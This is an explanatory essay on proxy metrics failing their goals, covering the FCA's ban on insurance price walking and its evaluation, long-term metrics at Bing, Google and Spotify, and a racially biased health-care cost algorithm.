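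Automatic renewal keeps drivers from forgetting to renew and then driving illegally and without cover. But a few firms used whether a customer had it to predict how much they would pay, and at least one charged higher margins to customers who did. Customers who accepted automatic renewal for convenience were unlikely to know that it could raise their price. In the FCA's data, it was associated with higher prices in home insurance but not in motor.

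Firms also said little about how their renewal prices worked. Since 2017 they had had to show last year's price beside the new one, and some attributed the increase to rising costs or taxes. None of the notices the FCA reviewed mentioned the end of an introductory discount or haggling, although 60% of surveyed customers who tried haggling said they got a lower price for the same cover.

### The case for charging different prices

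Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost, and economists do not regard it as always harmful. The practice lets an insurer offer a discount to a rival's customers without cutting prices for its own. If all insurers do this, competition can increase and the average price can fall. Cheap first-year policies reward people who shop around, and might let some people buy cover they could not otherwise afford.

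The FCA accepted this argument in principle but thought it depended on why some customers pay more. Someone who likes a familiar brand, or dislikes filling in forms, may knowingly pay extra to stay, and a rival can still win them with a big enough discount. But someone who wrongly believes the renewal price is competitive will not look for another offer, so a rival cannot win them with a discount.

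There was some evidence of both. Home customers who preferred a trusted brand paid a median margin of 39%, compared with 28% for those who preferred a lower price. Unaware customers paid higher margins than aware ones, by about 6 percentage points in home insurance and about 1 point in motor. The brand gap is larger, but it may exist because well-known brands charge everyone more. The FCA found no sign of higher margins among people for whom switching was the most trouble, although it had to estimate that trouble from survey answers.

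The interim report found little evidence for a more sophisticated defence, that insurers compete for customers' lifetime business. If insurers can tell in advance who will be profitable, this competition should lead them to offer those people especially low first-year prices, compensating them in advance for overpaying later. But unaware customers paid about the same margins in their first year as similar customers who were better informed.

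The evidence did not support the claim about access either, since insurers did not earn lower margins on low-income customers. Customers who got the cheaper deals also had to search and switch. Survey respondents valued that time and effort at about £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor, which cancels part of the saving.

Customers' views of the price gap depended on how the FCA described it. In its survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a similar new customer. About 80% thought it fair for people who shop around to save money.

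### A constraint on the renewal price

Since 1 January 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy may not charge more than it would charge the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel. The insurer may still predict who will stay and choose how high to set its prices, but this constraint on its optimiser means it may no longer raise someone's price for having stayed.

The constraint protects customers who don't shop around, because an insurer that wants to charge loyal customers more must also raise its price for new customers, who will see the higher quote on a comparison website and may go elsewhere.

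Suppose the insurer in the worked example signs up equal numbers of customers with a 90% and a 50% chance of renewing, and price does not affect those chances. To earn the same total profit while charging everyone the same price each year, it must charge about £265. New customers then pay £45 more than before, and those in their fifth year pay £75 less. The average price of a year's cover does not change, so customers as a group save only if stronger competition then cuts profits or the cost of attracting business.

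The FCA expected such competition to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance. Many of the firms and organisations that responded to its proposals doubted this. According to the FCA, they warned that new customers would pay more, and some thought people would stop shopping around, which would weaken competition and eventually raise average prices.

Rules introduced with the price limit require firms to ensure that their products offer fair value and to let customers cancel automatic renewal by at least the same means they could use to buy the policy. A senior manager must also confirm every year that the firm is complying with the pricing rules, or explain why it is not.

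### Evaluating a rule that applies to everyone

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, examined what happened next. They are economists at the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule, although an outside academic reviewed the work. They sampled roughly 10% of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, with data covering January 2019 to March 2024.

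The researchers used the fact that some policies had been subject to much more price walking than others. They could not compare affected insurers with unaffected ones, because the rule covered the whole market. A simple comparison of prices before and after January 2022 would mislead, because the pandemic had reduced driving and claims, and inflation then pushed up repair costs.

The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) sets out the method. The economists first sorted policies into about 15,000 groups with the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group they estimated

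margin = π × years with the insurer + other factors,

where π is the amount by which the margin rises with each extra year. A group whose margin rose by 3 percentage points a year has a π of 0.03, and a group with no price walking has a π of 0. They then estimated

price = the group's usual level + the month's general level + β × π × After,

where After is 0 before January 2022 and 1 from then on. The month's general level absorbs changes such as inflation that affect all groups alike. If β is negative, prices fell, relative to the general trend, in the groups where price walking had been heaviest. Multiplying β by the average drop in π gives the estimated effect on a typical policy.

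### Results for home and motor

The table shows the averages before and after the rule, not adjusted for inflation. The earlier figures for expected claims cover only 2021, and the shares of customers leaving are for policies in force in 2020 and in 2022.

| | Home, before | Home, after | Motor, before | Motor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £177 | £222 | £458 | £569 |
| Price for existing customers | £272 | £272 | £437 | £460 |
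| Expected claims | £92 | £138 | £312 | £349 |
| Customers leaving in a year | 26% | 25% | 39% | 40% |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers fell from about £95 to £49. New customers lost much of their discount, while the average price for existing customers stayed the same even though expected claims rose by about £45 per policy. Margins now rise much less with how long a customer has been with the insurer.

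But Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the average price of any type of home policy. They suggest that the home market may have too little competition for the rule to lower prices noticeably, because the ten largest insurers have about 80% of it, compared with 65% in motor. The effect may also have been too small for their method to detect. There is so far no evidence of the £1.7 billion in savings that the FCA expected for home customers.

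In motor insurance, new customers paid about £21 more than existing ones before the rule and £109 more after it. Chan and colleagues count this as a success because long-standing customers are on average safer drivers. Before the rule, they paid almost as much as riskier new customers, so insurers earned a much larger margin on them. That difference in margin has since shrunk, as it has in home insurance.

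Average motor prices rose in these years, but the rule kept them an estimated £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1%, lower than they would otherwise have been. The range of uncertainty is wide, from £0.68 to £12.59 per policy. Across 27.9 million policies, the estimated saving is about £185 million a year and £1.6 billion over ten years.

The lower end of the range is close enough to zero for weaknesses in the method to matter. The FCA says the range may understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats each group's π as known when it is an estimate. Insurers forced to cut prices in one group may also have raised them in groups where they had never practised price walking. The comparison would then count that rise as part of the first group's fall and exaggerate the saving.

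Early compliance could have the opposite effect. Many insurers changed their pricing before January 2022 to be sure of complying, so the "before" period may include some of the rule's effect. The economists measured π only in 2021, when some of these changes may already have begun, though they report that the average degree of price walking was steady before the rule took effect.

So the evidence that insurers greatly reduced price walking is strong, and the evidence that customers as a whole now pay less is weak.

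### Switching, costs and who gained

The rule did not stop people from shopping around, at least in its first two years. The overall share of customers leaving their insurer hardly changed. It rose a little among recent customers and fell among long-standing ones, as the FCA had expected, since cancelling had become easier and staying cost less.

Chan and colleagues conclude that switching became easier, and they expect savings of around £1 billion for customers and firms. But they did not measure how much time or money anyone spent on switching. Motor and home insurance prices also rose sharply in 2023, which could have led recent customers to leave even if switching had not become easier.

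Complying cost insurers more than the FCA had forecast, except that large firms' initial costs were lower. Small firms reported average initial costs of £5.0 million and yearly costs of £0.8 million, against forecasts of £2.2 million and £0.3 million. Large firms reported £6.3 million and £1.2 million, against forecasts of £9.4 million and £0.7 million. Only eleven firms provided these figures, and firms with high costs may have been more willing to provide them.

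Defenders of price discrimination correctly predicted that cheap first-year deals would become scarcer. They also predicted that average prices would rise, which has not happened in motor insurance, as far as the evaluation can tell. For home insurance, the evaluation found no statistically significant effect in either direction, so the question is still open. Nobody knows whether poorer customers gained overall, because the evaluation's data cover policies but not the circumstances of the people who hold them. Those who gained could be vulnerable people who never shopped around or rich people who didn't bother to, and those who lost could be keen bargain hunters or people on tight budgets who depended on the discounts.

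### Ways round the rule

In some groups of policies, margins still rise the longer customers stay. When the FCA investigated individual firms, it mostly found technical errors or explanations that it accepted. One was that people who choose an expensive policy for reasons other than price also tend to stay longer. The rule stops insurers from charging customers more because they have stayed, but still allows a higher margin on customers who give little attention to price, provided that the insurer charges it from the first year.

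Chan and colleagues also describe two strategies that would follow the wording of the rule but defeat its purpose. One is "brand cycling", in which a company launches a brand with low prices, attracts many customers, and then raises the price for everyone. The higher price deters most new customers, but the company can attract them with another brand. In the worked example, it could charge all customers of its old brand £340 and all customers of its new brand £220, and neither brand would charge renewing customers more than new ones.

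The other strategy is "tiered pricing". An insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sells a cheaper "Bronze" version, so it can compete for new customers without cutting the price for existing ones.

It is unclear how common either strategy is. The price comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since January 2022, but households short of money may have wanted cheaper cover. The evaluation found no general reduction in what standard policies include, and a quarter of the firms in its sample sold no essentials policies. Motor customers now pay more of each claim themselves, but the rule may or may not be the cause. A new brand or a basic policy can be a genuine product or a way to avoid the limit, and the FCA says it has to judge each case separately.

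## Revenue now or users who return: search engines

The insurers' measure worked for the insurers, but short-term revenue has often been a poor measure for search engines. A search engine earns money when people click on the advertisements on its results pages. A change that brings in more money this month can drive users away over the following year, and the search engine earns nothing from those who have moved to a rival.

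Search companies test most changes in controlled experiments, also called A/B tests. They show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another group, then compare the two on some measure. They use that measure to decide which changes to launch, so a bad one can lead a company to make thousands of wrong decisions.

### A bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives had set two main long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. The bug appeared to advance both, because users searched more and the implied revenue per search rose by roughly 18%.

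People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the bad results around them.

Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but gradually loses customers, so that their average lifetime value falls. On that view the bug was a clear proxy failure, because Microsoft would have lost money by leaving it in place. But the experiment did not measure the later loss. If revenue per visit had stayed 30% higher, users would have had to cut their visits by 23% before Bing earned less overall. A drop that large is plausible when results are very poor and users can easily switch to a rival, but less obviously so when results are only slightly worse or the page has one more advertisement.

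A former Amazon engineer recalls on the blog glinden (2012) that pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests and stayed on Amazon's site for months, until staff could show that the ads were reducing long-term revenue. He gives no figures.

### Why Bing chose sessions per user

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

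A session starts with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. In an experiment, the company decides how many users go into each group, so the first part can't tell it anything. That leaves

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session.

Suppose a user makes 20 queries a month, 2 in each of 10 sessions. A bug raises queries per session to 2.2, so she now makes 22. If she later gets fed up and comes back only 8 times a month, her total falls to 17.6. She is worse off from the moment the bug appears, even though her query count rises at first.

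Queries per session should normally go down as a search engine improves, because people find answers faster. But it also goes down when people give up, so a fall is good only if they found what they were looking for. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, because satisfied people come back more often. The Bing team therefore made it a key part of the metric it used to judge experiments. The team would have preferred to count tasks, such as booking a flight, but could not identify them reliably. Someone who fails to find a flight in the morning and tries again after lunch creates two sessions for one task.

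The team still tried to increase revenue, but without lowering sessions per user, so sessions also acted as a constraint. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on online experiments, describes a change at Bing that met this kind of constraint. Revenue increased dramatically, and the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

The weakness of sessions per user is that experiments hardly change it. In the slides for *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi treats the effects of Bing's experiments on this metric as normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A reported gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the average, so he would first look for a mistake in the experiment.

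Small losses are just as hard to notice. If twenty changes each lower sessions per user by 0.2%, each looks ordinary, but the combined drop is about 4%. Running each experiment longer doesn't necessarily help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the uncertainty about the percentage effect did not shrink as the experiment went on.

### How Google measured what users learn

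People may also keep using a search engine but stop looking at its advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on search advertising at Google, call this "ads blindness" in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). Good advertisements can have the opposite effect and make people more willing to click.

Showing more advertisements has an immediate effect, because people have more to click on, and a slower one, because they learn whether the advertisements are worth their attention. An ordinary A/B test measures the two effects together. Running the test for months doesn't separate them, because the immediate effect also changes with the season and with other system updates, and even a small change can hide the effect of what people have learned.

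One solution is to add a second stage, in which Google shows both groups the same page after one group has seen extra advertisements for several months. If the groups then click at different rates, the difference must come from their earlier experience. However, Google can't measure the long-term effect until it stops showing the extra advertisements.

The second solution gives results along the way. Every day, Google picks a new random group from a large pool of users and shows it the extra advertisements for that day only. These people have almost always seen the normal page before. Google compares them with a fixed group that has seen the extra advertisements since the experiment began. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so the season affects them equally, and what differs is their past. (Google actually tracked browser cookies, so one person with two browsers would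 count twice.)

The table uses invented figures for clicks on advertisements per 100 searches.

| Group | First day | Day 90, before Christmas |
|---|---|---|
| Normal page throughout | 10 | 12 |
| Extra advertisements throughout | 13 | 14 |
| Extra advertisements on that day only | 13 | 15.6 |

On day 90, the fixed group clicks 14 times per 100 searches and people new to the extra advertisements click 15.6 times, so three months of exposure has reduced clicking by about 10%. A manager who watched only the fixed group would see its clicks rise from 13 to 14 and wrongly think that people had got used to the extra advertisements. The immediate effect is still a gain of 30% over the normal page, but the gain after learning is only 17%. If exposure had reduced clicking by 25%, the fixed group would make 11.7 clicks per 100 searches, and Google would be showing more advertisements than on the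 normal page but getting fewer clicks.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. For instance, if half of the eventual change happens in the first month, another quarter happens in the second. About the same learning rate fitted all ten cases.

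They also built models that predict the learned effect from the quality of the advertisements, so that Google doesn't need a new long study for every decision. Each study took about three months and supplied a single data point, so they had very little data and had to keep the models simple. The models worked less well for changes to the design of the page.

### Fewer advertisements on phones

In 2011 Google used the results to change its formula for ranking advertisements. The new formula included the long-term effect of showing each advertisement, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, Google cut the number of advertisements by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures and were describing their own employer's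 work. Still, a company is unlikely to remove half of its mobile advertisements unless it believes the evidence.

This corrected a proxy failure, and users benefited because their annoyance was costing Google money. The new measure counts annoyance only if it makes people click less. People might eventually click less if an advertisement misled them into a purchase they regretted, but they would not if they never noticed they had been misled.

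The method also misses how advertisers respond to a change, because the experiment divides users into groups and the same advertisers deal with both groups. According to an internal document released in the American antitrust case over Google's search business (Google, 2023), the company was by then using a model of ads blindness to check the long-term effect of small changes, but it had no such model of how advertisers react to prices.

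### The argument over query growth

Google's ads researchers warned in 2015 against judging advertisements by short-term revenue. In 2019, its search staff argued about whether to accept a target for the number of queries, in emails that became public in the antitrust case.

On 5 February 2019 the Google ads executive Jerry Dischler announced a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to finish the quarter well behind plan. In his email (Fisher and Dischler, 2019, in *CONFIDENTIAL*), he listed slow growth in queries as the first of three causes and asked the Search and Chrome teams to investigate urgently.

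*Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019) shows that the search team was already discussing a proposed company goal of raising commercial queries by 2% that year. Commercial queries are searches by people who may want to buy something. Ben Gomes was head of search, and Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur were senior colleagues.

Thakur compared Google to a shopping mall. Each shop is a "journey", a set of searches with one purpose, and each product a visitor looks at is a query. The mall's owners want people to come back often and visit different shops, but they also want each visit to be efficient, so people may look at fewer products on the way to the one they need. He thought that a better mall would get more visitors in the long run, and that they would look at more products in total. He concluded that Google could not optimise closely for queries unless it stopped making searches efficient.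 He proposed counting queries and journeys per daily user.

Fox explained the ads team's view by comparing Google to a factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of each item and the search team for the quantity. The ads team was working systematically on price and felt that the search team wasn't doing enough about quantity. Fox still thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of advertisements on some mobile searches.

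As a compromise, he suggested that the target count changes that increase queries, such as helping users resume an earlier shopping search, and ignore changes that reduce queries by making searches quicker. Thakur replied that both kinds of change affect the same product and the same user. A team with this target would get credit only for increasing queries, so it would probably do less to make searches quicker.

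The number was removed from the company goals, but for an unrelated reason. A colleague feared it would leak and create expectations among investors.

Gomes was less decided than his most quoted lines suggest. He wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money", but he also thought it good to aspire to more queries and said he could be persuaded either way. A few months earlier, in an email titled *Wired* about an article in that magazine, Gomes (2018) had called growth the right focus as long as benefit to the user came first. He gave excessive notifications as an example of what could go wrong.

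### An unsent reply and a new measure

The emergency lasted seven weeks, according to *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report on the trial reprinted by The Star. Afterwards Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that queries were still weak and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

Gomes drafted an annoyed reply and showed it to colleagues but never sent it. In it, he pointed out that the team could easily raise queries in the short term by turning off spell correction or ranking improvements. Doing so would have deliberately reproduced Bing's bug. He told the court that he was describing things Google would never do, and the draft makes most sense as an argument against the target.

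Gomes and Raghavan then agreed to count groups of queries instead of individual queries. This is close to the count of tasks that the Bing team had wanted. In a presentation of Google's commercial goals for 2019, the target is growth in "commercial visits".

The pressure for more queries continued. In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), a thread from late April and early May, the ads team wanted Chrome to undo an address bar change that had been live for seven months. The change was better for users but led to fewer searches. When Chrome tested the old version on some users, a few noticed and reported it online as a bug.

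Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, offered other changes that would increase queries without making the browser worse. He warned that small annoyances add up, and that Google would lose far more queries if people left Chrome. Fox agreed that the newer version was better for users but doubted that it mattered much to them, and he thought the revenue could do more for Chrome if Google spent it on something else. His way of comparing the options was sensible, but it favoured revenue, because an experiment could estimate the revenue within weeks while Google could only guess at the harm to Chrome.

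In his last email in the thread, Dischler asked whether the group should reconsider undoing the change, because the company was about to miss its revenue plan for a second quarter. He added that he did not want staff to hear that they were doing it because the ads team needed revenue.

None of this shows that Google made its search results worse to sell advertisements. The company says its advertising systems do not affect the ordinary results. The critic Zitron replies in his newsletter, in *In Response To Google*, that advertising executives could still pressure the people who run Search, and the emails support that narrower claim.

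The risk of losing unhappy users may restrain a dominant search engine less than a smaller one. Google put its own share of the market at about 90%. Someone who dislikes Bing will probably switch to Google, but someone who dislikes Google may put up with it. A company in that position can lower quality further before sessions per user falls, so using that measure as the objective protects its users less.

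### Predicting a slow outcome from quick ones

Most companies can't wait a year to find out whether each change makes customers stay, so they look for a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome, such as sessions per user. A company can also combine several surrogates into a single prediction, which the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors call a surrogate index.

*The Boston Globe* used a similar prediction, learned from older records, to choose which subscribers should get a discount. The estimated long-term effect of a change is how much it raises the predicted outcome.

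This is right only if the early measures capture every way the change affects the outcome. The relation between the measures and the outcome must also be the same for people in the experiment as it was in the older records.

Sales quotas changed that relation at Wells Fargo, and a bigger "like" button could change it at a music service. Suppose people who like more songs are more likely to stay. The index then predicts the same gain whether the extra likes come from better recommendations or from the bigger button, even though a bigger button doesn't give anyone a new reason to stay.

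Tripuraneni and co-authors have developed a partial answer, which is to choose proxies using past experiments. The company looks for a measure whose changes matched the changes in the slow outcome in each experiment. The figures below are invented.

| Past experiment | Songs liked | Days of listening | Retention, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +4% | +1% | +0.5 |
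| Faster app | 0% | +2% | +1.0 |
| Bigger "like" button | +6% | 0% | 0 |
| More advertisements | −1% | −2% | −1.0 |

Days of listening is clearly the better proxy here, although songs liked might predict retention just as well among individual customers. Real results are noisier, and an experiment usually measures the effects on the proxy and on retention in the same people. If one group happens to contain more keen listeners, it will score higher on both measures even if the change did nothing. The company has to separate such chance differences from real effects before it relies on a match between the two measures. It also has to weigh how well a proxy predicts retention against how quickly it responds.

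Suppose the service starts sending a notification every morning. Many people open the app, play one song and close it, so days of listening go up by 3%. Going by the pattern in the table, retention should rise by 1.5 points. But none of the four experiments involved interrupting people to bring them back, and some people may delete the app instead. A proxy that predicted the outcome under past changes may fail under a new kind of change. It may also fail if the company pushes a familiar change much further than before, which is extremal Goodhart. The ratings used to train chat models can fail in the same way.

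### Guardrails and holdouts at Spotify

The music streaming company Spotify has had this problem with real "likes". Its usual long-term goal is retention, but its teams use short-term proxies to avoid waiting months for results. In *When Proxy Metrics Break* (May 2026), Spotify data scientist Schultzberg writes that he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term measure had barely moved. He suggests that too many likes might even reduce retention, if people come back to a library full of songs they don't love. He gives no data on these experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens at Spotify.

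Schultzberg wants teams to use a proxy to check a change but not to design one. They may count the likes that better recommendations bring, but they should not try to make the like button more tempting. The rule is useful, but it depends on people's intentions, and a team that needs a good quarterly result has a reason to interpret it loosely. Its members may also be working on something else by the time the retention figures arrive.

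Spotify therefore also uses guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than an acceptable amount. They are constraints, like Bing's rule that revenue should not rise at the expense of sessions per user. A team that increased engagement by making the app slower would fail a guardrail on speed. But guardrails cover only what somebody has thought to measure, and a test with too few users may miss real harm.

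Schultzberg also recommends using several different proxies, since it is hard to raise one artificially without the others falling behind. A lifetime-value model can hide that gap. If the model gives a lot of weight to likes, a team can raise predicted lifetime value just by getting people to click like, and the result looks like evidence about long-term profit. He suggests showing teams what goes into the model and tracking each part separately, because a predicted gain is suspicious if only likes have risen.

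For large changes, Spotify often compares the proxy with later behaviour. After an A/B test, it gives 90% of users the new version and keeps a holdout group of 10% on the old one for several weeks. It can then measure retention at, say, six weeks. Six-week retention is much better evidence than a count of likes, but it is still a proxy for whether people stay for years. Google's studies of ads usually ran for about three months, so a change that annoys people as slowly as extra ads did could look harmless after six weeks.

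## Cost as a measure of need: a health-care algorithm trained on other targets

In the cases so far, the measure changed along with products, staff incentives or market conditions, so it is hard to tell how much the definition alone mattered. A study of American health care comes close to isolating the definition's effect, because the researchers trained several models on the same patients' records and changed only the target, the outcome a model learns to predict.

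### Choosing patients for extra care

American insurers and hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with their usual doctor. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

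The software uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the total cost of the patient's care in the coming year, and the programme treats that prediction as a measure of need.

Cost was a reasonable choice in several ways. Insurers already record it for everyone, sicker people generally receive more care, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

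Cost measures the care that people receive, which can be less than they need. If someone cannot get time off work to see a specialist, the insurer pays nothing for the visit, but the person still needs it.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers obtained records for 2013 to 2015 from a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. All were enrolled in contracts that made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

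Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not accurately measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

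The researchers simulated a correction to see how this affected selection. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off for a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures are shares of the selected group, so 17.7% is not the proportion of Black patients who got help. A working algorithm would probably not reach the higher figure, because the simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody could have known in advance. It also adds sick Black patients from below the cut-off but not equally sick White ones.

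### Where spending and illness diverge

Among patients with the same number of active chronic conditions, the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than its White patients. Average cost alone would not suggest that Black patients were getting too little care, because theirs was higher, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2.

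Black patients also received a different mix of care, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still have trouble with transport, child care or time off work. Trust and doctors' attitudes probably matter as well. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

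Predicting costs more accurately would not have closed the gap. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same conditions. If a programme predicted costs perfectly and admitted everyone whose costs would reach $12,000, a White patient would need four conditions to get in. A Black patient with four conditions would cost only $10,200, so she would need a fifth.

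### Three targets, one set of records

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None of the models used race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year.

Each model then picked the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows how much of each outcome those patients accounted for, and how many of them were Black.

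| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model's 14.1% is lower than the commercial product's 17.7% because they are different models, and the cost model was trained on this hospital's patients instead of a national sample. Comparing the rows of the table isolates the effect of the definition. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share.

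Each target here puts different people first, as the coffee shop's three measures did with Ana, Ben and Cara. The disagreement is harder to see here than it was in the shop, because these models perform similarly on the usual tests.

### Why an accuracy test misses a bad target

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as "notably similar", which is a little generous, since the patients picked by the conditions model had 41% more of the active chronic conditions than those picked by the cost model. These two models are much closer on avoidable costs, capturing 18.2% and 18.7% respectively. A manager comparing them only on avoidable costs would see almost no difference, although the conditions model selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the cost model.

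This can happen because a total does not depend on who contributes to it. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 14 go to Black patients. If 13 Black patients replace 13 White patients with the same avoidable costs, the programme's total avoidable costs stay the same while the Black share rises to 27%. The targets are also closely related, because very sick people tend to score high on all of them. They differ mostly for patients whose spending is unusually high or low for their level of illness, and an average over all patients hides these differences.

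A more basic problem is that developers usually test a model against the outcome they trained it to predict. On total cost, the cost model scores 16.5% and the conditions model 12.1%. This test shows which model predicts cost better, but not whether cost is the right thing to predict.

Checking for racial bias does not help if the check uses the same target. A common test is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In symbols, it requires

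E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. With cost as Y, the commercial algorithm roughly passed. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. With chronic conditions as Y, it failed badly. Someone therefore has to choose a second outcome that is closer to the real goal, and then compare the groups at equal scores.

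*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tries to automate part of this. Its method, AEquity, compares how readily a model learns each possible target for different groups. The study applied it to the same three targets with data on 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased target. This could let a hospital avoid fully training a model for each target, but the method can only compare outcomes that someone has already recorded.

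### Doctors with the score in front of them

Hospitals often rely on human judgement to correct a flawed score. Here, doctors made the final decision on many enrolments and had information about each patient's health and costs.

How the hospital chose patients within each band of risk scores made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, and it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

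The simulations leave out factors that doctors and administrators may have had good reason to consider, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home. Even so, the enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as the 3.4% expected from a random draw within the bands, so the doctors were not selecting for the total burden of chronic illness.

### Changing the target

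After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same risk scores.

The two sides then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

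This is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the measured bias, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off. Bias was measured by the number of chronic conditions, and the new target trained the model to predict health, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. The test also left out people on public insurance and did not follow anyone through a care programme. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for general use. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study named neither the product nor its developer, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what happened next.

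In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors write that algorithms far more often aim at the wrong target than aim at the right one and miss it for some groups. They advise developers to worry about what a model predicts rather than which variables it uses, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

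The second half of that advice is too strong if it means that inputs don't matter. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, an artificial version of the hospital's records that protects patients' privacy. It trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well they identified people with at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that if a developer has only a proxy to train on, leaving out some inputs can make the score both more accurate about need and fairer. For example, past spending may predict future spending better than it predicts illness, so a model without it predicts cost less well but may track illness more closely.

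### Which goal did cost fail?

According to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), some companies predict cost as a stand-in for future need, while others predict it to find expensive patients and spend less on them.

For a hospital with the first aim, this was a proxy failure. The programme gave places to healthier people while sicker people went without, and the hospital gained nothing from it.

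Total cost was a poor target for the second aim too. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, but they raise spending on primary care and help at home. A payer who wants savings should therefore target avoidable costs, and the model trained to predict them found more of these costs than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%).

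Switching to avoidable cost would also have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%, so that change would serve the interests of both the payer and Black patients. Counting chronic conditions instead would raise the Black share to 26.7% but capture less avoidable cost, so a payer who cares only about money has no reason to do it. Better data would not resolve this conflict of interest.

### Diagnoses are a proxy too

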